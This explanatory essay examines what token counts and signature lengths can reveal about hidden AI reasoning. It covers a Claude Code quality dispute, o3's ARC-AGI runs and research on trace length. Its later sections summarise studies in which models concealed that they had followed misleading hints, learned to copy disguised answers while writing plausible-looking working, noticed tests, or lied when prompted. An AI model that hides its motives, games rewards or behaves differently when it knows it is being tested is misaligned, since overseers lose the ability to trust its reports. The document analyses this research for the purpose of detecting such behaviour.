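The text that benvanik compared with the signatures was probably a summary, at least for the longer blocks. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, sells access to Claude, and its guide to extended thinking described the readable text from Claude 4 models as a summary before the dispute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Did I catch Claude cheating* claims that Anthropic summarizes only what comes after about the first 500 tokens. If that is right, many short blocks held the complete reasoning, because a typical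 block in these logs was only a few hundred characters long. Anthropic hasn't published such a threshold, although its current guide describes the first few lines as more detailed on Opus 4.6 and earlier models.

According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the signature contains the full reasoning trace in encrypted form. A cryptographer's blog post, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), also reports that the encrypted block grows and shrinks with how hard the model thinks. The signature may therefore be a better measure of the reasoning than the text that benvanik used to validate it as a proxy.

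Judging by the conversion factor, the visible text may have been shorter than the trace. Signatures appear to be in Base64, which encodes three bytes as four characters, so 1,464 characters hold about 1,100 bytes. That is about twice the space needed for 553 characters of English. The rest could be reasoning that the summary left out or other data that Anthropic puts in the signature.

A high correlation before 12 March does not show that the 0.378 multiplier still applied afterward. If Anthropic had added 800 characters of other data to every signature, the estimates would have risen by 0.378 × 800 ≈ 300 characters, hiding a real fall from 600 characters to 300. Signature formats do change, and according to Anthropic's guide, signatures are much longer on Claude 4 and later models than on earlier ones. There is no evidence of a change in March 2026, but benvanik's logs contained no new text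 to check the estimates against. He could have got some by turning the summaries back on for a few sessions, which Claude Code allowed.

### Anthropic's explanations

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that the setting that hid the text was "a UI-only change" and affected neither the reasoning nor its budget. Hiding the text reduced delays because Anthropic didn't have to produce summaries. Cherny didn't dispute that reasoning had become shorter in February. He named two changes that would have affected it: Opus 4.6 launched with adaptive thinking as the default on 9 February, and the default effort dropped to medium on 3 March.

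After another user sent identifiers for five conversations, Cherny read them and found that Claude Code had requested high effort every time, so the new default wasn't the cause. The turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, had "zero reasoning emitted", while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off while the team investigated.

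Five conversations can't show that the missing reasoning caused the made-up details. Adaptive thinking skips reasoning when a request looks simple, and recalling a version number may look simple but be easy to get wrong. One person wrote that the workaround made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the conversations tried it and soon reported similar errors.

On 23 April the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

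* **Lower effort.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
* **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
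* **Shorter text.** On 16 April, it told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic said each change had affected different users at different times, which made the overall decline look broad and inconsistent. Two unrelated experiments had also hidden the bug from its staff. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints reflected real problems, although the models themselves weren't at fault. A software executive told LeadDev that Anthropic's explanation came about seven weeks after the change to the effort default. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had felt "gaslit" by the company's response in the meantime.

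### Matching the estimates to the changes

This table puts benvanik's estimates next to the dates that Anthropic and Cherny gave:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Estimated reasoning in the median block |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Opus 4.6, with adaptive thinking by default | about 2,200 characters before, 720 by late February |
| 4 March | Default effort from high to medium | 560 from 1 to 5 March |
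| 5 to 12 March | Text hidden in stages | 600 from 12 March |
| 26 March | Bug starts dropping earlier reasoning | no separate estimate |
| 16 April | Instruction to write less | logs had already ended |

The most suspicious claim was that Claude reasoned less because Anthropic had hidden the reasoning. According to the analysis's summary, the hiding "correlates precisely" with the drop in quality. But the proxy's estimate of reasoning was slightly higher after the text disappeared than just before. If the conversion factor stayed the same, the estimates support Cherny's statement that hiding the text didn't affect the reasoning.

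The claim that reasoning became shorter in February is much better supported. All the text was still visible then, so nobody needed a proxy to measure its length. Cherny's explanation also fits the timing, since the baseline ends on 8 February and adaptive thinking became the default the next day. The new mode and the new model arrived together, so nobody can separate their effects using the logs. The lower effort default can't explain a drop that had already happened by late February, though it may have contributed to the smaller one in March.

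Anthropic's April account doesn't mention adaptive thinking. The earliest cause it gives dates from 4 March, but benvanik's reads per edit had already fallen from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the week after. Either something Anthropic left out was also making Claude Code worse, or part of the decline came from changes in benvanik's own work.

The analysis also claimed that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load. When signatures were grouped by hour of day, the longest median length was 2.6 times the shortest before 8 March and 8.8 times the shortest afterwards. But the longest median after 8 March came from 13 blocks recorded at 1 a.m., and the next longest from 50 blocks at 6 a.m. Without those two hours, the later ratio is also about 2.6. These figures therefore don't show that load affects how much Claude reasons, though it may.

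Sub-agents could also have affected the estimates. According to InfoQ (2026), Reddit users pointed out that Claude Code delegates work to Haiku, a cheaper model, and Anthropic didn't address this in its account. The analysis doesn't separate thinking blocks by model. If more of the blocks in March came from Haiku, and Haiku writes shorter traces, the median would fall even if Opus reasoned as much as before.

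### What the proxy could not detect

The problem Cherny found was turns without reasoning. These turns have no thinking block, so they have no signature whose length could be measured. Suppose Claude writes 600 characters of reasoning on each of ten turns, and later writes 600 on six turns and nothing on the other four. The average over all ten turns falls from 600 to 360, but the median thinking block is still 600 characters long.

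The analysis doesn't report how many turns had no thinking block, but its totals suggest there were many. The main agents on the four projects it covers made 69,836 requests in March alone, while the logs for the whole two months contain 17,871 thinking blocks. Even if every block had come from those requests, about three quarters of the requests would have had none. That may be normal for a coding agent, which often makes several simple tool calls in a row. A rise in that share since January would have been stronger evidence of reduced reasoning than the length of the remaining blocks.

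The proxy would also have missed the bug from 26 March, because the bug removed old reasoning from the requests and didn't necessarily shorten new reasoning. For example, on the last turn of a 20-turn session with 600 characters of reasoning per turn, the model should have had 19 × 600 = 11,400 characters of earlier reasoning to refer to. With the bug, it had at most the latest 600, but its reply could still contain a normal thinking block with a normal signature.

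Some of benvanik's other measures may reflect the effect. His interruptions almost doubled between the period ending 23 March and the period ending 1 April, which fits a model that kept losing its earlier reasoning. But they had already increased sixfold before the bug existed, and whatever caused that increase could also explain the later one.

The input token counts would have been a better place to look for this fault. Anthropic caches a conversation's earlier text so that it doesn't have to reprocess it on every request. Removing old reasoning changed that text, so the requests missed the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits faster than expected. Users could have inferred from a sudden rise in uncached input that something was changing the history, even though the reasoning count stayed normal.

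Users could, in principle, have found the cause themselves by comparing the requests that Claude Code sent from their computers before and after 26 March, because the new instruction to discard earlier reasoning was in those requests. benvanik had already set up a proxy server to inspect Anthropic's replies and confirm that they contained no reasoning text.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether its servers limited reasoning under load, or read the full traces to see whether shorter ones left out useful work. Anthropic states that it never intentionally degrades its models and that its API was unaffected, but users can't verify either claim. benvanik asked the company to report a thinking token count even when it hides the text. Anthropic added a count to its libraries in late May. That count would have replaced the signature as a measure of length, but it wouldn't have revealed the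 bug either.

### An earlier inference about o3

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, observers used metadata to infer how its reasoning was organized, whereas the Claude Code dispute was about how much a model had reasoned. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported tests of o3 on ARC-AGI, its set of visual puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 with either 6 or 1,024 samples per puzzle, and the larger setting used about 172 times as much computation. With 6 samples, o3 solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles, using 33.5 million tokens and costing $2,680.

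François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, inferred from this that o3 was doing a form of program search. Ordinary program search generates many programs and tests them to find one that solves the problem. In Chollet's account, o3 instead searches through chains of thought, guided by the language model. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives this search as the reason a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens and cost thousands of dollars. A passage quoted in *Merry Christmas from OpenAI* states only that o3's mechanism "appears to be" a search of this kind.

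The published figures allow a rough check:

33,500,000 / (100 puzzles × 6 samples) ≈ 55,800 tokens per sample.

The larger setting used about 171 times as many samples (1,024 / 6), which accounts for nearly all of its extra computation. The average sample was therefore about the same length in both settings. The cost of $2,680 for 33.5 million tokens is exactly $80 per million, so it provides no independent evidence.

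These numbers confirm that o3 generated many traces for each puzzle, which ARC Prize already knew because it had been told how many samples to run. They don't show whether the samples interacted. OpenAI could have run 1,024 separate attempts and chosen the most common answer, without guided search. If the length per sample were fixed, voting and guided search would use the same number of tokens.

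The higher score with more samples doesn't settle the question either, because a simple vote among the samples can produce such a gain. According to Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, o3 scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles with 6 samples and 91.5% with 1,024. Suppose that on one puzzle the right answer appears in 30% of samples and the most common wrong answer in 20%. The wrong answer will often win with 6 samples, but the right one will almost certainly win with 1,024.

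Puzzles on which the right answer is rare would distinguish the two explanations. If the right answer appears in 5% of attempts and a wrong one appears in 30%, more attempts won't help the right answer win a vote, but a system that checks its candidates could still find it. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* repeats a claim that o3 relied on external verifiers of this kind. Testing that claim would require the answers from the individual samples, which a total token count doesn't include.

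ARC Prize's run times could have helped show how the model generated a sample. At 80 tokens per second, a single trace of 55,800 tokens takes almost 12 minutes to generate, so a much faster reply would suggest faster hardware or parallel traces.

In Davidson's study, the o3 that OpenAI later sold averaged only 304 reasoning tokens when comparing social media posts, so it didn't need a wide search on every question. This does little to explain the December system, because those comparisons were much easier than ARC puzzles and OpenAI may have changed the model before release.

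### Inferring a cause from a change in metadata

In both cases the metadata fitted the proposed cause, but it fitted at least one other cause equally well or better. Chollet's search and a plain vote would produce the same token total. In the logs, the estimates did not fall further after the text was hidden, as they should have if hiding it had reduced the reasoning. They did fall further after adaptive thinking arrived.

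Unlike o3's observers, Claude Code's users could change the suspected causes one at a time, because Claude Code had separate settings for effort, adaptive thinking and the display of summaries. A user could have taken 50 typical coding tasks, started each from the same version of the code, and run them with only one of these settings changed. If restoring the summaries had left the signatures and the success rate the same, the user could have ruled out hiding the summaries as a cause within a day or so.

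That experiment still can't reproduce Claude Code as it was in January. Anthropic had replaced the default model and updated the program, so a user who began testing in April had no original version to compare with. Running a fixed set of tasks every week, and recording the effort setting and model version, would have provided a baseline. It would also have removed the effect of benvanik's move from three sessions to ten, which more data from his ordinary work could not do.

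## What a token count cannot tell apart

The debate about o3 stalled because guided search and a simple vote would use the same number of tokens. Every inference from a token count has this problem, even when the count is exact, because many different traces have the same length. Suppose a model could write either of two one-token words at each of ten points in a trace. That alone allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different traces of the same length, and a real model has far more options at far more points.

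A count can reject a hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicts a different length. Imagine that a customer asks a company's chatbot for a refund, a written rule covers the case, and the usage record shows 600 reasoning tokens. The ranges in this table are invented:

| What the model did | Reasoning tokens it would use |
|---|---|
| Answered at once | 0 to 50 |
| Weighed the rule against the request | 400 to 800 |
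| Ignored the rule and checked the refund amount twice | 400 to 800 |

The count rules out an immediate answer, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the other two explanations. According to Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(600 tokens | weighed the rule) / P(600 tokens | checked the amount).

If both explanations are equally likely to produce 600 tokens, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Another thousand calls wouldn't help if both predict the same distribution of lengths, because each call would multiply the odds by 1.

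### The most that one count can carry

Information theory puts a number on the limit. Suppose a provider reports counts in steps of 64, as OpenAI did for o3-mini, and no count exceeds 2,304. A call that reasons at all then returns one of 2,304 / 64 = 36 values, which carry at most

log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits.

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a reader can answer at most about five such questions from a single count. A count carries 5.2 bits only if all 36 values are equally common. If half the calls returned 64 tokens and the rest were evenly divided among four other values, each count would carry 2 bits on average.

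An exact count of up to 2,304 tokens would carry at most 11.2 bits, while a trace of 2,304 tokens would hold 2,304 bits even if the model had only two equally likely choices for each token. Some of the information in the count also reflects things unrelated to deliberation, such as how wordy the model is and random variation between identical calls.

### Equal length, different reasoning

Readable traces show that this problem occurs in practice. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang reanalyzed three tasks from data released by de Varda and colleagues, in which six open-weight reasoning models attempted the same items as people. H-ARC uses the colored grid puzzles of the ARC challenge, INTUIT asks for physical and social intuitions about short stories, and Cortes asks two-choice questions about how things relate to one another.

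Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same item. The regression predicts the logarithm of an attempt's length from whether it succeeded, with a separate term for each item to absorb its difficulty. This table converts the results for people and models, fitted separately, into percentages:

| Task | People's successful attempts, compared with failed ones | Models' successful attempts, compared with failed ones |
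|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| INTUIT | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Cortes | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the grid puzzles, people who solved an item had usually spent longer on it than people who failed, while the models wrote more when they failed. The Cortes result for models is fragile, since each model made only five to eight errors. Also, when Wang fitted people and models together, the models' successful attempts came out shorter than their failed ones.

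Item difficulty still accounts for most of the extra length of wrong answers. Wang's estimates for the grid puzzles imply that models wrote about 3.4 times as much on an item that every model failed as on one that every model solved. On the same item, failed traces were only about 26% longer than successful ones. Each model tried each item just once, so this same-item comparison is between different models, say DeepSeek-R1 failing a puzzle and gpt-oss-120b solving it. It doesn't show that a single model's long attempts at a puzzle fail more often than its short ones.

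Wang then compared the traces' content, adjusting for length, item and model. On the grid puzzles, failed traces had 0.43 more hedges (such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me reconsider") per 1,000 characters, or about four more in a trace of 10,000 characters. On Cortes, failed traces had a less varied vocabulary, and their share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher.

A token count would not show either difference, because both appear between traces of comparable length. Hedging didn't differ significantly on Cortes, and repetition didn't on the grid puzzles, so someone who had learned from the puzzles that failing models hedge more would have misread the relational questions.

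### Why tokens are unequal units of work

A model passes every token through the same layers, so each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic. But the model's prediction of a token may settle in an early layer or keep changing until the last ones. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to measure reasoning effort.

After each layer, they converted the model's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. They compared these probabilities with the final layer's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence falls to 0.5 or less. If that happens only in the last 15% or so of the layers, they call it a deep-thinking token. In a model with 36 layers, such as gpt-oss-120b, this means layer 31 or later. The measure for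 a whole trace is

deep-thinking ratio = deep-thinking tokens / all tokens.

In an example from gpt-oss-120b, the model's predictions for words such as "and" settled in early layers, while its predictions for the text after "+" or "=" settled in late layers. The prediction for the answer, 13, settled in earlier layers once the answer had appeared in the text. A trace that keeps repeating its conclusion would therefore gain many tokens but few deep-thinking ones, which are tokens whose predictions settle only in late layers.

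Chen and colleagues sampled 25 replies to each question from eight model variants on four benchmarks. They sorted the replies into five groups by length or by deep-thinking ratio and correlated each group's average with its accuracy. The average correlation was −0.59 for length and 0.69 for the ratio. For length, even the sign depended on the effort setting, as these results for gpt-oss-120b show:

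| Benchmark | Correlation of length with accuracy, low effort | Same correlation, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.50 | −0.96 |
| AIME 2024 | −0.17 | −0.76 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.87 | −0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.68 | −0.97 |

Correlations across only five averages tend to be extreme, and if the groups mix questions, difficulty could explain part of the correlations. Even so, a caller who didn't know the effort setting couldn't tell whether a long trace from this model was a good or a bad sign.

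Another of their experiments controls for difficulty by comparing replies to the same question. They generated 48 replies per question with gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, kept half, and took the most common answer among those. On AIME 2025, keeping the longest half gave 86.7% accuracy and keeping the shortest half gave 87.3%, so choosing by length made little difference. Keeping the half with the highest deep-thinking ratios gave 94.7%. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the gain was smaller on GPQA Diamond, where accuracy was 73.2% for the longest half, 73.3% for the shortest and 74.7% for the half with the highest ratios.

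The ratio in this experiment uses only the first 50 tokens of each reply, so it can hardly measure how hard the model worked on the whole problem. It may partly measure something else, such as how promising the opening was. Calculating it also requires the model's internal states, which closed models don't expose.

### What training does to the measure

Developers can change how long a model reasons without changing how hard a question is for it. Suppose that in training a right answer earns 1 point and each reasoning token subtracts 0.0001 points. A 500-token check subtracts 0.05 points, so it increases the expected score only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. If the developer doubles the penalty, the threshold rises to ten percentage points, and the model learns to skip checks that add seven or eight. Its traces become shorter, although the questions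 are as hard for it as before.

Developers do train models this way. Chen and colleagues cite Group Filtered Policy Optimization, a training method that filters out longer replies and reportedly shortens reasoning without reducing performance.

Training can also favor length. Wang describes stopping as a decision about value, in which a model continues as long as

expected improvement from the next step > cost of the next step.

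If training has rewarded features common in long replies, such as restating or visibly rechecking, a model may keep writing after further steps have stopped making its answer more likely to be right. A long trace could then mean that the model still predicted that more steps would help, that extra tokens carried little penalty, or that it had learned to write at length.

This limits comparisons between model versions. If an update cuts the average trace from 800 tokens to 400 and accuracy stays the same, the new version may think less or just say the same things more briefly. Briefer wording might also shrink a 60-token gap between two prompts to 30. Researchers therefore have to work out what a given length means separately for each version.

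### Weighing a rule, noticing a test, hiding a motive

The questions people most want to answer about closed models concern the content of the reasoning: whether a model considered a rule before acting, realized it was being tested, or had a reason that it left out of its answer. Researchers have looked for signs of all three in readable traces, but few have checked whether the length of the reasoning is a sign of any of them.

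**Weighing a rule.** No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether trace length shows that a model weighed a rule. The nearest evidence is about moral choices. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as missing out on a raise by admitting that a colleague had done the work. Models told to deliberate for more sentences were generally more likely to recommend honesty.

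This doesn't make a long trace a sign of an honest answer, because the researchers set the length themselves. They also had another model read Gemma 27B's traces, cut off just before the decision, and predict the outcome. It identified about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only about 53% of those that ended in deception, where guessing would give 50%. Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons. If reading about 1,000 words of deliberation didn't reveal a coming deception, the word count alone is very unlikely to.

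The count also doesn't show when a model is considering whether to follow an instruction, as Claude apparently did in Lee and Lai's association test.

**Noticing a test.** Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, came closest to testing whether noticing a test changes the length of hidden reasoning. They gave gpt-oss-20b the same mathematics problems in exam-like and casual wording. The exam-like wording lengthened the hidden reasoning by an average of 363 characters at medium effort and 296 at high effort. Telling the model that someone would review its reasoning lengthened it by over 1,000 characters.

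But the exam-like prompts also asked the model to show its steps, while the casual ones asked for only the answer. That request may have produced the extra text, and the researchers didn't check whether the longer traces mentioned a test. At high effort, the two versions of the prompts requesting citations produced traces of nearly equal length (740 and 737 characters).

Other studies looked for awareness in the text instead of the length:

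* *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that reasoning versions of three models detected tests more often than the ordinary versions, by 9 to 31 percentage points. This compares types of model, so it doesn't show that a longer trace from the same model is more likely to include suspicion.
* *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment that measured how likely a model was to write that it was being tested. The signal was there before any reasoning, which suggests that the prompt mostly determines it and that it doesn't build up as the trace gets longer.
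* *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) rarely found models mentioning a test, and warns that they are probably sometimes aware of one without writing it down.
* *Propensity Inference* (2026) left out models whose reasoning its researchers couldn't consistently read, and didn't use token counts as a substitute.

None of them tests whether a longer trace from a given model is more likely to mention a test.

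**Hiding a motive.** In a direct test, length did not reveal whether a model was hiding a motive. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key. In the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, Young searched both the trace and the answer for words acknowledging it.

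| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases | Median trace length |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% | 4,832 tokens |
| Trace only | 55.4% | 4,276 tokens |
| Neither | 11.8% | 4,348 tokens |

Traces were slightly longer when models admitted the hint in the answer than when they mentioned it only in their reasoning. In a random pair with one trace from each group, the one from the first group would be longer about 53% of the time. Comparing the medians within each model showed no significant difference.

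An answer that omits the hint isn't always an attempt to conceal it, since many answers were just a letter. The word search could also produce false matches on common words such as "source" and "pattern", and about 6.5% of the cases hit an output cap. But in one trace, gpt-oss-120b planned what to leave out of the answer, and the trace's length would not have revealed this.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small open-weight models on mathematics problems whose correct answers were disguised as problem numbers. The models learned to copy the number while writing plausible working, so the trace didn't reveal the shortcut. During training, the length of their reasoning changed much as it did in models without the shortcut.

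Cutting the trace off at various points and forcing an answer did reveal the shortcut. A model that copies the number can answer correctly almost from the start, whereas one that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning. This method requires control of the trace, as budget forcing does. A token count would have revealed the shortcut in only one case, in which the smallest model, trained on programming with a faulty checker, learned to skip reasoning altogether.

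### Longer traces for prompted lies

*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for token counts. The researchers put 210 multiple-choice questions to Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss-120b, and repeated the set up to 20 times. One prompt told the model to play a truth-teller, another a liar, and a third a "bullshitter", who speaks without caring whether a statement is true. All three models used fewer reasoning tokens as truth-tellers than in either other role.

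Morales and colleagues expected lying to take more effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to know the truth and suppress it. They predicted that a bullshitter, who can ignore the truth, would use the fewest tokens, but it used more than the truth-teller. Suppressing the truth can't explain that, so at least some of the extra tokens probably have another source, such as working out how to play an unusual role. The bullshit condition was a valuable control, because comparing only truth and lies would have seemed to confirm the theory.

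An average difference in token counts is also not enough to detect lies reliably. Suppose truthful replies average 500 reasoning tokens and lies average 600, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300. A rule that flags every reply above 550 tokens would catch 57% of the lies and wrongly flag 43% of the truthful replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, the rule would flag about 4,350 replies, of which 57 would be lies. Lies would therefore make up 1.3% of the flagged replies, compared with 1% of all replies.

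Morales and colleagues say they haven't shown that token counts can detect spontaneous deception. Their models lied because the prompt told them to, so the role itself may have lengthened the trace. Young gave all the models the same kinds of hints, and trace length didn't distinguish models that didn't mention the hint from those that did.

### A defensible procedure

Token counts can still test a claim about a closed model if the claim predicts a length and the researcher can show what else would produce it. Suppose the claim is that a chatbot weighs a privacy rule before it answers. The test could go as follows:

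1. **State the prediction in advance.** The researcher writes down, for example, that adding the privacy rule to the prompt will lengthen the trace by at least 150 tokens more than adding an irrelevant rule of the same length.
2. **Calibrate on readable models.** The researcher runs the same prompts on several open-weight models, reads the traces, and marks those that discuss the rule. If these aren't longer than the others, the test stops here.
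3. **Hold the item fixed.** Every question appears with the privacy rule and with the irrelevant one, so that hard questions can't end up mostly on one side.
4. **Repeat the calls.** A common rule of thumb for the number of calls per condition is 16 × (standard deviation / difference)². With a standard deviation of 300 tokens and a difference of 150, that is 64 calls with each rule. The calls with the two rules should alternate, so that any change on the provider's side affects both.
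5. **Record the conditions.** The log should include the exact model version, date, effort setting, output cap and full usage record.
6. **Include a control task.** This is a fixed set of questions with no rule at all, which the researcher repeats at the start and end. If its counts change, the model or the counting has probably changed too.

Suppose the privacy rule adds 180 tokens and the irrelevant rule adds 120. Only 60 of the 180 tokens can then be attributed to the privacy rule's content, so the prediction fails. Without the irrelevant rule for comparison, the 180 tokens would have seemed to confirm the prediction.

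Calibration also shows how strong the evidence from a token count is. Suppose that 80% of the readable traces that discuss the rule are longer than 500 tokens, as are 40% of those that ignore it. A count above 500 is then twice as likely if the model discussed the rule, so it turns even odds into odds of 2 to 1. This is useful evidence, but much weaker than reading the trace.

Wang proposes a further step for readable models, which is to assign token budgets at random to repeated runs on the same item and measure

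P(correct | budget set to b, model, item).

If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra tokens help on average, even if many long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, trace length past that point is a poor measure of useful work.

Calibration is the weakest part of the procedure, because the closed model may use its tokens differently from the open-weight ones. In the privacy example, a closed model might weigh the rule in 20 tokens where the open models take 150, and the test would wrongly indicate that it had ignored the rule. Calibrating on several open-weight models from different developers can reveal this risk. If they use different numbers of tokens to weigh the same rule, there is no reason to expect the closed model to match any one of them.
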